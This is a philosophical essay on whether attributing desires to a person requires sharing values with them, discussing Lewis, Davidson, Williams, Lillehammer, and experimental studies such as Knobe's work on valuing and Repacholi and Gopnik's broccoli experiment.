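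In his *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis corrected the theory so that the best interpretation of a person is the one that does best for his kind as a whole. This matters for people with odd desires. Suppose that a certain state in one model of pocket calculator is the state of having a particular number stored in register 17, and that one calculator has a manufacturing defect, so the state no longer does in it what it does in the others. Lewis thought that we would still rightly say that the defective calculator has the number in register 17. Similarly, Karl desires fame if he is in the state that is a desire for fame in most people, even if attributing that desire makes poor sense of Karl himself.

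It follows that a man could have hundreds of pointless desires like the radio man's and no others, as long as he was an exception. The principle of charity would count against attributing only such desires to a creature if its whole species were like that.

### Long life and its rival

In another paper from 1983, Lewis argued that we need Charity because perverse interpretations can fit everything a person does. To illustrate, suppose the woman from the bakery is going to leave the loaf on her brother's doorstep and will never find out what became of it. She can wrap it or not. Here are two accounts of her, with invented figures.

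| Account | Outcome | Chance if unwrapped | Chance if wrapped | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | He eats it | 75% | 95% | 10 |
| Ordinary | He throws it away | 25% | 5% | −6 |
| Perverse | He eats it | 25% | 5% | −6 |
| Perverse | He throws it away | 75% | 95% | 10 |

On the ordinary account, the expected utility of leaving the bread unwrapped is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × (−6) = 6, and that of wrapping it is 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−6) = 9.2. The perverse account gives the same totals. On both accounts she wraps the bread, but on the perverse one she does so hoping that her brother will throw it away. Lewis showed, for a simplified model, that whenever two possible courses of events involve the same evidence and the same behaviour for a person, we can exchange the probabilities and utilities we assign to them in this way without changing what we predict she will do.

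Lewis excluded perverse interpretations by requiring the interpreter to assign attitudes that we would think reasonable for someone who had lived the person's life. Part of this requirement is to favour beliefs and desires about more natural properties, which are shared by things that really resemble one another. Green is more natural than "green if examined before 2100 and otherwise blue", because things that fit the second description needn't resemble one another.

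Lewis compared the desire for a long life with the desire to live long unless one was born on a Monday, and in that case to live for an even number of weeks. If Karl was born on a Tuesday and knows it, he would see the same doctors whichever desire he had. If we showed him a birth certificate that said Monday and he took no interest in counting weeks, we could still attribute the second desire to him by supposing that he secretly thinks the certificate is a forgery. Lewis would prefer to attribute the first desire because its object is less of a patchwork. Karl could have the second, but only if something about him warranted attributing it.

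Something can be natural without being valuable. Being in pain is as natural as being free from it, and throwing bread away is as natural as eating it. So this part of Charity removes the clause about Mondays but doesn't help with the woman who hopes that her brother will throw the loaf away. For her, Lewis needed the rest of the requirement, that her attitudes be reasonable.

In *Making sense of reasons*, Beesley (2011) tries to explain what reasons for action are by saying what makes a person interpretable, so his theory of interpretation can't assume values without being circular. He begins with decision theory and formal semantics, the mathematical study of meaning, but accepts Susan Hurley's argument that formal rules don't determine people's preferences.

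Simplicity doesn't solve the problem for Beesley. He considers measuring it by how briefly we could describe the object of a preference in the language of basic physics, as Lewis proposed for the meanings of words. Suppose someone who isn't tired wants to sleep because they have an early flight to Australia to give a talk. Their preference is understandable, but a physical description of its object would be enormous. A preference for sleeping when one isn't tired over sleeping when one is would be shorter to describe, but much odder.

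Beesley suggests instead that it is a brute fact that interpretable creatures draw certain distinctions and not others. Hurley would object that some of these distinctions, such as the one between brave and cowardly acts, are evaluative. He replies that we might separate the descriptive part of bravery, presumably something like facing danger for a purpose, and let that part limit what people can prefer. Beesley claims only that this position is available, not that it is true.

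So even this attempt needs more than formal rules. But what it adds is a list of things creatures like us tend to want, not things worth wanting. Its weakness is that the list would have to hold as a brute fact about every possible interpretable creature, which is hard to believe. The list would be easier to explain as a fact about human beings, but then it would be good evidence of what another human being wants and wouldn't show what any agent must want.

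### Why Lewis disagreed with Davidson

Lewis made Charity part of the definition of desire, but he didn't agree with Davidson that anything with a mind must mostly value the right things. In his part of Smith, Lewis and Johnston's *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), he proposed that something is a value, roughly, if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. He took valuing something to be desiring to desire it, so a smoker who wishes he had no craving for cigarettes doesn't value them.

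This theory made Lewis uneasy because it comes close to implying that different things would have been good if our dispositions had been different. A necessary link between mind and value would remove the worry, since no creature with a mind could then have dispositions very different from ours. Lewis found such a link "intelligible and interesting, but too good to be true".

Lewis's principle of Charity is too weak to support the correctness claim. He said that Karl ought to desire what we desire, or what we would have desired in his place, and admitted that this is only our opinion. If our basic values were mistaken, an interpretation that gave Karl the same mistakes would satisfy the principle. Charity is also one of six principles that Lewis expected to conflict, so Karl's behaviour can outweigh it. At most, his theory supports a loose form of the sharing claim for the typical members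 of a species.

### Williams on reasons and feelings

Robert Williams, a philosopher at Leeds, appeals to the reasons there really are instead of our opinion about them. His *Affect, desire and interpretation* summarises the theory he published in 2020, in which the correct interpretation of a person is the one that best rationalises how she is disposed to act, given her evidence. By "best rationalises" he means that the interpretation makes her respond as well as possible to good reasons, including moral ones, and not only that it makes her attitudes consistent.

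On this theory, Karl wants to live a long time rather than to live for an even number of weeks, because living for an even number of weeks isn't worth anything. Williams thinks reasons also limit how strongly a sensible person wants things. He slightly prefers granary bread to white, and it would be unreasonable for him to prefer it as strongly as he prefers sitting in a warm room to being tortured to death.

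Williams's theory builds real values into the facts about what people want, but it establishes the correctness claim only if people's behaviour always allows an interpretation on which their basic values are mostly right. An interpretation that makes people as reasonable as possible may still not make them very reasonable, just as an examiner who gives every paper the highest mark that the answers allow will still fail some students.

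Williams himself found a difficulty in how the theory treats strength of desire. Bob hates running and most other things, to varying degrees. Another man, Bob*, loves running and most other things, also to varying degrees. They have had the same sensory experiences and make the same choices. When they both go running, Bob is choosing the least bad of his options, while Bob* is choosing the best of several good ones. They also seem to have the same reasons for wanting things. The theory therefore attributes the same desires to them, although Bob* obviously wants to run more than Bob does.

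Williams's solution is to add people's feelings of pleasure and displeasure to the evidence. The philosopher Adam Pautz had suggested that such feelings give us reasons to desire things. Williams disagrees, because people often feel bad about honest criticism of their work but still want it, and they should try to relax rather than want it less. He proposes instead that our feelings and desires ought to match. If believing something is true pleases a person, she ought to want it to be true for its own sake, as strongly as the belief pleases her. This gives a man who enjoys other people's suffering no reason to start wanting them to suffer, since he can also remove the mismatch by ceasing to enjoy it.

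Williams counts this match as a kind of coherence and puts coherence before good values, so his theory now assigns Bob low levels of desire and Bob* high ones. It also gives the woman selling her house a factual basis for comparing the two buyers, which Davidson tried to provide with shared values. It does this only if pleasure can be compared between people, which Williams assumes, much as we might assume that people's colour experiences belong to the same range.

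Feelings are an imperfect guide to desires. Williams discusses a woman who devotes her life to campaigning against climate change but gets much angrier about somebody pushing in front of her in a queue. He concludes that she is partly irrational, which seems fair. Still, the more an interpretation relies on feelings, the less it needs values. In the revised theory, Williams uses values mainly to choose between interpretations that fit everything else equally well.

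### Dispositions to act

Other theories of desire don't involve comparing whole interpretations. According to Michael Smith, a desire that something be the case is a state that disposes a person to bring it about and tends to persist when she notices that it isn't the case, whereas a belief would tend to disappear. The object of her desire is whatever she is disposed to bring about, given her beliefs.

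Those last words allow the perverse account of the woman again, since if she believes that wrapping bread makes her brother throw it away, then her wrapping it shows that she wants him to. But we can use her evidence to limit the beliefs we attribute to her. She has often seen that wrapped bread stays fresh and that people eat fresh bread. If she had sensible beliefs and wanted her brother to throw the loaf away, wrapping it would have an expected utility of 0.95 × (−6) + 0.05 × 10 = −5.2 and not wrapping it would have −2, so she would leave it unwrapped. The fact that she wraps it therefore counts against the perverse desire, and we haven't assumed anything about whether feeding a brother is worthwhile.

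A defender of the perverse account could add that she enjoys wrapping things. We can test this by telling her that the paper will make the loaf soggy. If she stops wrapping it and puts it in a tin, the defender has to add that she also enjoys using tins, and that she loses interest in each precaution as soon as she hears that it doesn't work. We can reject this, like the clause about Mondays, because it replaces one simple desire with several unrelated ones.

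Karl's case is similar. If he comes to believe that he was born on a Monday and still doesn't care about even numbers of weeks, he lacks the rival desire. If he starts counting weeks, he has it, however pointless it is. His dispositions don't always settle which desire he has, because we could invent a rival whose odd clause applied only in circumstances too complicated for him to understand. We then need something like Lewis's naturalness to favour the plain desire.

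This is a strong reason to think that, for most desires, values belong only to the method of attribution. The interpreter may guess that the woman is fond of her brother because most people are fond of theirs, but whether the guess is right depends on her beliefs and dispositions. The dispositional theory does need charity about beliefs, since without it the perverse account would still fit just as well. Assumptions about value might matter more for wishes that nobody can act on, such as a hope that people in some distant century were happy. But a person can usually tell us about these wishes, in words whose meaning we have learned from the rest of what she says.

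### Reward and learning

Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder explain what a person desires by what happens inside the person. In their theory, wanting something for its own sake consists in having a mental representation of it that drives reward learning, the unconscious process that strengthens whatever led to a reward. A woman wants her brother to be healthy if good news about his health has this effect on her, even if she can do nothing about his health. The theory therefore covers some desires that a person's dispositions to act do not determine.

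The theory of reward also handles Karl's case, up to a point. When a scan shows that he will probably live for years, the thought of living for years sets off the learning signal, and the thought of living for an even number of weeks doesn't. But we have to know that the first thought is about living for years and not about the patchwork that fits the same scan. We can use the theory to identify which representation matters, but we have to assume what it represents. The variable labelled "P_win" in Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example raised the same problem.

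Arpaly and Schroeder's theory doesn't require a person to see something good in what she wants, although the word "reward" suggests that it does. A cigarette can drive learning in a smoker who thinks smoking worthless, and he then wants cigarettes in the same sense as he wants his children to be happy. We would have to bring in values only if we needed them to say what his representations are about. Since beliefs use the same representations, whatever determines what a belief is about should be enough to determine what a desire is about.

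### Biological function

Ruth Millikan and David Papineau explain what representations are about by appeal to their history. The function of a heart is to pump blood because pumping blood is how hearts helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. Papineau likewise holds that the object of a desire is the result that the desire has the biological purpose of producing. Millikan's theory is similar, and adds that learning mechanisms can give functions to desires that no ancestor had, such as the desire to complete a collection of bus tickets.

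History rules out Karl's rival desire as Lewis described it, because living for an even number of weeks if born on a Monday did not help his ancestors leave more descendants. A rival desire that differs only about the future is harder to rule out. Wanting a long life until 2100 and a short one afterwards would have had the same effects so far. Millikan and Papineau can reply that the desire spread because it helped his ancestors stay alive, and that the date had nothing to do with it. This is reasonable, but it relies on preferring explanations in terms of natural properties, as Lewis did.

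A more serious problem is that a successful desire has a series of useful effects. The desire for something sweet led our ancestors to a sweet taste, then to sugar, then to energy and eventually to children. All of these effects help to explain why the desire survived, yet a child who has it wants only something sweet. Theories of function need a rule that picks out the effect the child wants. They also have the awkward consequence that Robin, Ludwig's accidental copy of a human being on a desert island, doesn't want blackberries however hungry she gets, because she has no evolutionary history.

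Biological functions bring in a standard of success and failure, since a heart that doesn't pump is defective, but not a standard of worth. The hooks on a tapeworm's head have the function of holding on to its host's gut, and we can discover this without approving of it. If a theorist decided whether a child wanted sweetness or energy by asking which was better for the child, the method would rely on a value. But that value would be a fact about what benefits children, and the child could want the sweet without seeing any benefit in it.

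## How much of ethics the argument requires

Suppose Davidson was right that nobody can have desires without having values. We would still need to know which values. They might be only the norms of consistency, or they might also include personal goods such as safety, comfort and company. The moral claim requires more than these, because a thoroughly selfish person could care about all of them.

In "The Objectivity of Values" (1995), Davidson proposed that people who had all the facts right and fully understood one another would agree on their basic values. He called the values people would have if they knew the facts "enlightened". He also thought that value judgements are true or false in much the same way as factual ones.

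### What Davidson meant by "objective"

For Davidson, a judgement is objective if its truth doesn't depend on who makes it, or on the society or period they live in. The right thing to do can still vary with the circumstances. Plato remarked that it may be right to hand a weapon to a man surrounded by thieves, but wrong to hand it to a deranged man who wants to kill himself. Both judgements could be correct no matter who makes them.

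Objectivity in this sense also allows for real moral conflicts. Someone may make an innocent promise and then learn that keeping it will cause terrible misery. The philosophers Bernard Williams and Philippa Foot argued from such cases that moral judgements can't be objectively true. If the person really ought both to keep the promise and to break it, we seem to have accepted a contradiction. Davidson replied that the duty to keep promises isn't absolute. It still applies, which is why the person is right to feel regret, but a more pressing duty can overrule it.

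Davidson thought we should ask whether the properties of things are systematically related to the attitudes they cause, rather than whether values are "out there" in the world. Weights and colours have no location either, although heavy and coloured things do. Red things tend to cause people to believe the things are red, and precious things tend to cause people to prize them. A child learns "That was wrong" much as she learns "It's warm in here", by noticing what people apply the words to. Later she can decide that she or other people have applied them wrongly.

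Davidson also argued from grammar. If I say, "I ought to visit my sick friend and I will", my sentence is true only if both halves are true, so the half about what I ought to do must be capable of truth. Simon Blackburn accepts that we can reply "That's true" to a moral remark, but thinks we are only endorsing the speaker's attitude. Davidson objected that this doesn't explain how we can reason validly from moral premises, since a valid argument takes us from truths to truths. If he was right, some moral judgements may be true. But we still wouldn't know which ones are true, or whether everyone who has desires must accept them.

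### Disputes and shared criteria

Davidson's argument for convergence is about what a dispute requires. Two crowds can throw rocks at each other without disagreeing about the truth of anything. Two people disagree about whether an action was cruel only if they have the same action in mind and mean the same thing by "cruel". Davidson thought that to mean the same thing they must share criteria for using the word, and that these criteria determine which of them is right.

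Lillehammer, in *Davidson on Value and Objectivity*, calls this "the argument from criteria". We can set it out like this:

1. Anyone who makes a value judgement must have the concepts it contains, such as the concept of cruelty.
2. Everyone who has mastered such a concept accepts the same criteria for applying it.
3. If two people apply the same concept and reach opposite verdicts, at least one of them is wrong about whether the action meets the criteria.
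4. Anyone who is wrong about this is ignorant of some non-evaluative fact.
5. People who know all the non-evaluative facts will therefore agree.

Suppose two neighbours hear a dog yelping in a farmer's yard. Both think it is cruel to hurt an animal for fun. One says the farmer is being cruel, but the other can see over the wall that he is pulling a thorn out of the dog's paw. When she explains this, the dispute ends. If they both knew everything about the thorn and still disagreed, Davidson would suspect they meant different things by "cruel". He held that a disagreement is genuine only if ignorance or confusion can explain it.

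Saying that informed people who still disagree must mean different things makes convergence too easy to achieve, because no disagreement could then count against the thesis. The argument also applies only to people who already share the criteria. Two duellists may agree that an insult requires bloodshed if the man who gave it was sober, and a witness could then settle their dispute by telling them how much he had drunk. An onlooker could fully understand this rule and still think that no insult requires bloodshed.

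### What Lillehammer thinks would converge

Lillehammer doesn't challenge Davidson's theory of interpretation, but asks what it would show about values if it were true. This depends partly on what Davidson meant by "basic" values. They might be:

- values from which a person derives her others
- general values as opposed to particular ones
- a large part of all the values she has
- core values, which an interpreter can least do without in making sense of her.

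Lillehammer chooses the last meaning, because Davidson thought of a person's attitudes as a web in which some are more central than others but none is the basis for all the rest.

Lillehammer also distinguishes two kinds of convergence. Harry and Andy might each want pickled eels for himself, or they might both want Andy to have the eels. If Harry has a sweet tooth, he may prefer ice cream for himself while agreeing with Andy about who should get what. Lillehammer doesn't take Davidson to predict that everybody would want the same things for themselves.

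On a modest reading of the thesis, Davidson meant only that people have to agree about some values before they can disagree about others. Lillehammer points out that this leaves most moral disputes unresolved. Communists, liberals, libertarians and the Taliban all believe in justice in some sense, but this agreement helps little unless we can decide between their ideas of it. To show that informed people would agree about more than these shared values, Davidson needs the argument from criteria, and Lillehammer gives three reasons why it fails.

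People may share criteria that are evaluative. Two friends may agree that they should compliment a third on his singing only if it will do him good. They may agree that a compliment would make him happier and more conceited, but disagree about whether this would be good for him. Criteria can also conflict, as when a compliment would be kind but not quite honest, and there may be more than one reasonable way to balance them.

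Davidson accepted that existing criteria may not cover a new kind of case. He thought there may be no truth about whether a man was brave if he died without ever facing a situation that called for courage, because we have never had to decide whether to call people like him brave. He said the same about some very difficult or unusual moral problems. Lillehammer replies that abortion, income tax and the sharing of scarce resources aren't unusual. People have proposed plenty of criteria for these cases and still disagree.

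Finally, people who share a concept can disagree about some of its criteria. Suppose two villagers are deciding how to divide a fund among the labourers, and one thinks a just division depends on effort, while the other thinks it depends on need. Even if they know exactly how hard each labourer works and how many children he has, they won't agree about who should get more. Davidson could say that they have two different concepts, both called "justice", and so aren't really disagreeing. Lillehammer answers that they would still have to decide which concept to follow in dividing the money.

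The principle of charity limits how much an interpreter and an agent can disagree about values, but the interpreter can accept disagreement about any particular substantive value if there is enough agreement elsewhere. Lillehammer concludes that Davidson has established convergence only for a limited core of values. The clearest examples are formal ones, such as being consistent, taking all one's evidence into account and acting on what one judges best overall.

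Lillehammer also infers that many moral questions may have no determinate answer. This follows only if we explain objectivity, as Davidson does, by the criteria people share. Someone who thinks there are moral facts that don't depend on agreement could say that one of the villagers is right, even if no amount of information would convince the other. But she would need a different argument, since Davidson's theory of interpretation wouldn't support this claim.

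Davidson came close to giving up the moral claim. In his 1986 essay on comparing how much people want things, he conceded that fairness, justice and social welfare "play no favored role" when we attribute preferences. The woman selling her house can work out what both buyers want without deciding which of them it would be fair to sell to. Davidson could still say that the question of fairness has a true answer, but he couldn't argue for this on the grounds that she needed the answer to understand the buyers.

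Engel argues in *Davidson on the Objectivity of Values and Reasons* (2017) that even if Davidson's argument succeeded, it would not lead to moral realism, the view that there are facts about right and wrong that don't depend on what anybody thinks or feels. He bases this on Davidson's conception of value and writings on emotions. Verheggen and Myers are more hopeful, but Davidson deliberately set aside the question of whether values are real. He expected us to lose interest in it once we understood how evaluations can be correct or incorrect, which wouldn't satisfy a realist.

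### The envoy and the tyrant

To see which values an interpreter needs, suppose a tyrant rules a city on a river, and a town upstream has refused to pay its taxes. A neighbouring country sends an envoy to find out what he will do. She learns that he is buying grain and mending carts, and that the only road to the town floods every April. He has also cut taxes for only half of the town's guilds. He enjoys watching executions and has never shown any concern for the people he rules.

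The envoy predicts that he will march in March and hang the town council in the market square. He needs the road, so he will leave before it floods. The grain is for his soldiers. He has treated the guilds differently so that they will quarrel instead of uniting against him. He will hang the councillors in public because this will frighten more people and because he will enjoy it.

To reach this prediction, she must share several things with the tyrant:

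- *Logic and simple arithmetic.* If the road is the only way to the town and it is under water, the carts can't get there.
- *The norms of consistent choice.* If he wants the town and knows what taking it requires, he will usually do what is required.
- *Most plain beliefs.* Soldiers need food, wet roads are slow and people who have been hanged don't come back.
- *Probably some everyday likes and dislikes.* She needs enough of these to translate his words for pain, hunger and fear.

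The argument doesn't require an agent to have any particular everyday like or dislike. If the tyrant doesn't care about comfort and sleeps on a stone floor, she can take account of this. She could do the same if he were reckless about his own safety, though she would have to revise some of her predictions.

There is also a good deal that she need not share:

- *His ambition and his pleasure in executions.* She only needs to know about them.
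- *His indifference to the townspeople.* She may be horrified by it and still allow for it.
- *Her own moral values.* He can be without fairness, mercy and honesty, and she can still predict what he will do.

The envoy has to understand fairness to explain the tyrant's tax policy, which works only because people resent being treated unfairly. The tyrant has to understand it too, but neither needs to care about it. A confidence trickster may know exactly what will make his victims feel cheated without caring about fairness. Similarly, the tyrant has to know that people suffer in order to be cruel, but he doesn't have to think their suffering matters.

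We can check this by replacing the envoy with someone as cruel as the tyrant. She would look at the same grain, carts and road, and would also expect him to set out in March. If she could interpret him as well as the kind envoy can, one person without moral values can interpret another.

A defender of the moral claim might say that no real tyrant is quite like this, since most of them are fond of somebody and have to keep their promises to their guards. That may well be true, but the envoy can interpret the tyrant whether or not he has moral values. Suppose he could cheat the guards of a month's pay without their ever finding out. If he would still pay them, she can attribute some loyalty to him; otherwise, she can conclude that he pays them only to protect himself.

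The defender might appeal instead to the tyrant's moral vocabulary. The tyrant calls the town's refusal to pay "unjust", and the envoy notices that he uses this word exactly when somebody disobeys him. Davidson would advise her to translate it as "disobedient". She and the tyrant then have no dispute about justice, but only because he has no word for it. She still wants to prevent the hangings, and he still wants them to go ahead.

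Lillehammer says much the same about Anscombe's Nazi, who spends his last hours trying to kill children. Davidson's theory arguably allows us to attribute that aim to him, provided his other attitudes are largely coherent and respond to the world as we take it to be.

### Whom people describe as valuing something

In everyday life, people seem to use their moral views when they say what somebody values. Knobe and Roedder argued in *The ordinary concept of valuing* (2009) that moral considerations are part of the concept of valuing. Kauppinen describes two of their studies, from an early draft, in *Lovers of the Good* (2006).

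One study used two versions of a story about a man called George. In the first, George grows up in a racist culture and believes he ought to favour his own race, but sometimes wants to treat people equally. He feels guilty about his racism and wishes he could get rid of his desire for equality. In the second, the conflict is reversed, and George believes in equality but has racist desires. On average, people said that the first George valued racial equality but that the second didn't value racial discrimination, although most philosophical theories of valuing would treat the two men alike.

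The other study gave the same story to two groups of people. Susan had a religious upbringing but became an atheist at college. She now thinks sex before marriage is acceptable and wants to have sex with her fiancé, but she feels guilty about it and wishes she didn't. Members of a Mormon Bible study group thought waiting until marriage was good and said Susan valued waiting too. People in Manhattan parks saw nothing especially good or bad in waiting and didn't attribute this value to her.

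Newman, De Freitas and Knobe tried to explain such results in *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (2014). They gave 54 undergraduates one of two stories about a man called Jim, whose urges conflict with his considered beliefs about race. His urges lead him to promote equality in one story and discrimination in the other. The students rated how far they agreed that Jim actually valued what his urges led him to do. They then rated whether his feelings, his beliefs and his "true self" (the person he really is deep down) were drawing him towards it. The table gives the average ratings on a scale from 1 (strong agreement) to 9 (strong disagreement).

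| Statement about Jim | Urges towards equality | Urges towards discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| He values it | 4.41 | 6.63 |
| His true self draws him towards it | 4.07 | 5.63 |
| His feelings draw him towards it | 3.93 | 4.22 |
| His beliefs draw him towards it | 6.33 | 6.59 |

Only the differences in the first two rows were statistically significant. The students' ratings of Jim's true self also helped account statistically for what they said he valued, while their ratings of his beliefs and feelings didn't. Newman and colleagues concluded that people tend to think everyone has a true self that draws them toward being good, and that they count an urge as a value if they think it comes from that self.

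The students answered the question about values before the one about the true self, so some may have chosen their second answer to fit their first. But Newman and colleagues also ran an experiment that directly changed people's beliefs about the true self, and they concluded from the whole series of studies that these beliefs cause the difference.

"Good" here means what the respondent thinks is good. In an earlier study that Newman and colleagues describe, participants judged a man whose considered view of homosexuality conflicted with his feelings. Liberals tended to say that his view belonged to his true self if it was in favour of gay people but not if it was against them, and conservatives tended to say the opposite.

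Moral views also affect what people say about happiness. Newman and colleagues gave 161 adults stories about people who nearly always felt good and were very satisfied with their lives. Some lived decently, like a nurse who helps her patients, and others didn't, like a nurse who poisons them. Participants rated their agreement with "she is happy" or "he is happy" from 1 to 7. The average was 6.25 for the decent people and 5.21 for the others. In *Person as Scientist, Person as Moralist*, Knobe takes experiments of this kind to show that moral considerations are part of the basic abilities people use to make sense of the world.

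The row about feelings is the most useful part of the table for working out what desires require, because whether Jim's feelings draw him towards something is close to whether he wants it. The students' moral views made no clear difference here. They were about as ready to say that he felt drawn to discrimination as to equality. A study of 54 people could easily miss a small effect, but this one gives no reason to think that people must approve of something before they can see that somebody wants it.

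### Kauppinen's explanation

Kauppinen agrees that we are more likely to say that someone values a thing if we value it ourselves, but he denies that the thing's goodness is part of what makes it true that the person values it. A juror may be readier to believe a witness she likes, but her liking him isn't part of what makes his testimony true. Similarly, our moral views may affect our judgement about what George values, even if what he values is purely a fact about his psychology.

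Kauppinen explains the results by the principle of charity. Both Georges have conflicting attitudes, so people fill in the rest of the story to make sense of them. The George who grew up among racists is like Huckleberry Finn, who believes he ought to turn in an escaped slave but can't bring himself to do it, because he has come to see the man as a person. We can easily imagine George having similar experiences and beginning to doubt what he was taught. It is much harder to imagine what could make a convinced egalitarian feel guilty about helping people of other races. People therefore treat that guilt as a kind of malfunction and conclude that he really values equality. As a result, they no longer think of the two men as psychologically alike when they answer.

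This happens only because the men are in conflict. Kauppinen points out that nobody has difficulty attributing terrible values to Hitler. Moral charity helps people choose between interpretations when the evidence supports more than one, but they don't need it to interpret someone whose bad values are obvious.

He also gives a more ordinary reason for charity. Almost anyone we meet probably knows that it is wrong to kick a man who is lying on the ground, so we will usually be right to assume that a stranger knows it. But we can give up such assumptions. The envoy might begin by assuming that the tyrant has some pity, and stop assuming it after the tyrant's first few executions. So this reason gives us good advice for dealing with strangers, but it doesn't show that anyone with desires must have moral values.

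To test his explanation, Kauppinen proposed asking people about parts of George's mind that the story doesn't mention, such as whether he has doubts about his moral beliefs and whether he feels bad when he sees someone in serious pain, whatever their race. If people fill in the story charitably, those who answer yes should be more likely to say that he values equality. Newman and colleagues' results don't settle this. They found no clear difference in what people thought about Jim's beliefs and feelings, which counts slightly against Kauppinen, but they asked only whether these drew him towards equality or discrimination, not about doubts or sympathy.

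Kauppinen's explanation seems at least as good as the proposal that valuing is a moral concept, and it accounts better for why we so easily attribute values to Hitler. But it is a problem for anyone who wants to use moral charity to determine what people value. If he is right, the Mormons and the people in the parks were both being charitable to Susan by their own standards, and they reached different conclusions from the same story. Davidson could say that the story doesn't contain enough evidence to determine what she values. To find out, we would have to ask her, for instance, whether she would advise a younger sister to wait.

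## Values the interpreter does not share

If Susan says she would advise a younger sister to wait, a stranger can accept that she values waiting even if he sees nothing especially good in it. According to the sharing claim, he couldn't do this for most of her basic values, because he would have to share many of them. But perhaps he only needs to be able to make sense of them, which is a weaker requirement and can mean more than one thing.

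### Holding a value and making sense of it

Someone who thinks that interpretation limits what an agent can value might make any of three demands:

- The interpreter holds the agent's values herself.
- She could come to hold them.
- She can see how someone might hold them.

Suppose a woman's brother spends all his holidays going to hear string quartets. If she loves quartets too, she shares his value. If they bore her, but she would grow to love them after a few concerts with someone who told her what to listen for, she could come to share it. If she is tone-deaf, concerts won't help. But she knows what it is like to find a garden beautiful, so she can see how someone might feel that way about sounds she can't tell apart.

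The requirement that the interpreter could come to hold a value needs a restriction. A blow to the head might leave a person caring about anything at all, so every value would meet the requirement if any cause counted. The requirement is informative only if it means that she could come to hold the value through experience or reflection that helped her appreciate it.

Seeing how someone might hold a value also takes more than predicting what they will do. A man may know which stamps his wife will bid for at an auction and still not understand why she values them.

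### Broccoli and crackers

Children under two seem able to attribute to someone else a taste they do not share. Repacholi and Gopnik (1997), in *Early Reasoning About Desires*, tested 81 children aged about 14 months and 78 aged about 18 months. Each child had 45 seconds to try two foods, Goldfish crackers and raw broccoli, and 93 per cent preferred the crackers. An experimenter then tasted both foods in front of the child. She looked and sounded delighted with one and disgusted by the other, for about ten seconds each. For half of the children she liked the crackers and hated the broccoli, and for the rest she did the reverse. She then held out her hand halfway between the two bowls and asked, "Can you give me some?"

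In the younger group, 68 per cent of the children gave her nothing, as did 30 per cent in the older group. The table shows how many of the others gave her the food she had liked.

| Age | She had liked the crackers | She had liked the broccoli |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 13 of 18 (72%) | 1 of 8 (13%) |
| 18 months | 22 of 29 (76%) | 18 of 26 (69%) |

The younger children mostly gave her crackers, whichever food she had liked. The older ones usually gave her what she wanted, even when they didn't like it themselves. When she had liked the broccoli, the younger half of the 18-month-olds chose wrongly 50 per cent of the time and the older half only 8 per cent, so this ability may be very new at 18 months.

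The result for the 14-month-olds is weak because only eight of them gave her anything when she had liked the broccoli. Repacholi and Gopnik suggested that many didn't want to share food with a stranger, and that some were confused by a person who seemed to like broccoli. They also considered whether the 18-month-olds just wanted to see her happy face again, but thought this unlikely because the children found her disgusted face more interesting and often laughed at it. According to Hobbs and Spelke (2015), the wider evidence about when children understand other people's preferences is conflicting. *Learning to reason about desires*, a later paper, investigated what kind of evidence brings about the change and whether training could produce it in younger infants.

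If Repacholi and Gopnik are right, an 18-month-old who doesn't want broccoli can still tell that someone else does. The child doesn't have to be able to acquire the taste either. Three children who had liked both foods seemed to prefer the broccoli after watching the experimenter enjoy it, but most of those who gave her broccoli still preferred crackers.

The experiment shows much less about values. Liking broccoli isn't the same as thinking it worthwhile, and the experimenter was like the children in almost every other way. She smiled at food she enjoyed, as they do, and wanted more of it. The experiment didn't test how a child would interpret someone who shared none of its likes. The 14-month-olds seem to assume that everybody wants what they want, and a follower of Davidson might point to this. But even if children begin with that assumption, it doesn't follow that people must have similar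 desires to have any.

### What we would want in the agent's place

The children could see from the experimenter's face what she liked. When we don't have such direct evidence, we often ask what we would want in the other person's place. Richard Grandy made this into a rule for interpreters in "Reference, Meaning, and Belief" (1973). Under his "principle of humanity", we should prefer the interpretation that makes the relations among the agent's beliefs, desires and the world as similar as possible to our own.

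Grandy offered the principle of humanity as an improvement on the principle of charity. In his example, Paul arrives at a party and says that the man with a martini is a philosopher. The only man he can see with a martini glass is drinking water from it and is not a philosopher. In the garden, where Paul hasn't been, a philosopher is drinking a martini. If we tried to make Paul's remark true, we would say that he meant the man in the garden. Grandy preferred to say that Paul has a false belief about the man in front of him, because we would have made the same mistake in his place.

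The two principles can also lead to different attributions of desire. Suppose an old man buys two loaves every Monday. He eats one and locks the other in a cupboard until it goes mouldy, then crumbles it on the windowsill for the birds. His neighbour likes birds and sees no point in keeping bread that nobody will eat. If she attributes her own desires to him wherever they fit, she will say that he buys the second loaf for the birds. Then she learns that he nearly starved as a boy during a siege. She thinks that after such a childhood she would want spare bread in the house even if she never ate it, so under the principle of humanity she should attribute that desire to him. She can check this by seeing whether he still buys two loaves after the birds have flown south.

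Davidson could agree with her. In his later writings, he told interpreters to avoid attributing errors they couldn't explain, and the siege explains why the old man wants bread he won't eat. Lewis's version of charity, which derives Karl's desires and ours from the same basic values, would also give Grandy's answer. Davidson could add that the neighbour and the old man share a basic value, since neither wants to go hungry.

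The principle of humanity leaves open how much of the other person we should take on when we put ourselves in his place. If we take on only his circumstances and his evidence, we keep our own tastes. A woman who loathed liquorice would then conclude that a man in a sweet shop does not want liquorice. If we take on his tastes as well, we can conclude only that he wants what he wants. The neighbour did something in between. She imagined having had the old man's childhood and used what she knew about the effects of hunger to work out what it would have made her want.

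This works when something in a person's life would have given us the same desire. Philosophers have described several imaginary people whose desires have no such explanation.

### The man who counts grass

John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), imagined an intelligent man who earns his living by solving difficult mathematical problems but whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in park squares and well-trimmed lawns. Bruckner, in *Quirky Desires and Well-Being*, calls him the classic example of someone with a strange desire, just ahead of Anscombe's man with the saucer of mud. Other writers have mentioned people who want to copy out *War and Peace* by hand or to make a giant ball of string from short lengths. Bruckner says the grass counter baffles us because it is hard to understand what he sees in counting.

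Rawls suggested that the man might count grass to avoid other people, having acquired an aversion to them early in life. He might also find it calming, as others find knitting, or be trying to set a record. Any of these explanations would help an interpreter see how someone could want to count grass, because she knows what it is like to want peace and quiet or to win.

Rawls then supposed that there was no such explanation, and that the man enjoys counting grass and nothing else. An interpreter can still partly understand him. Like the tone-deaf woman whose brother loves quartets, she knows what enjoyment is but can't find it in what he enjoys.

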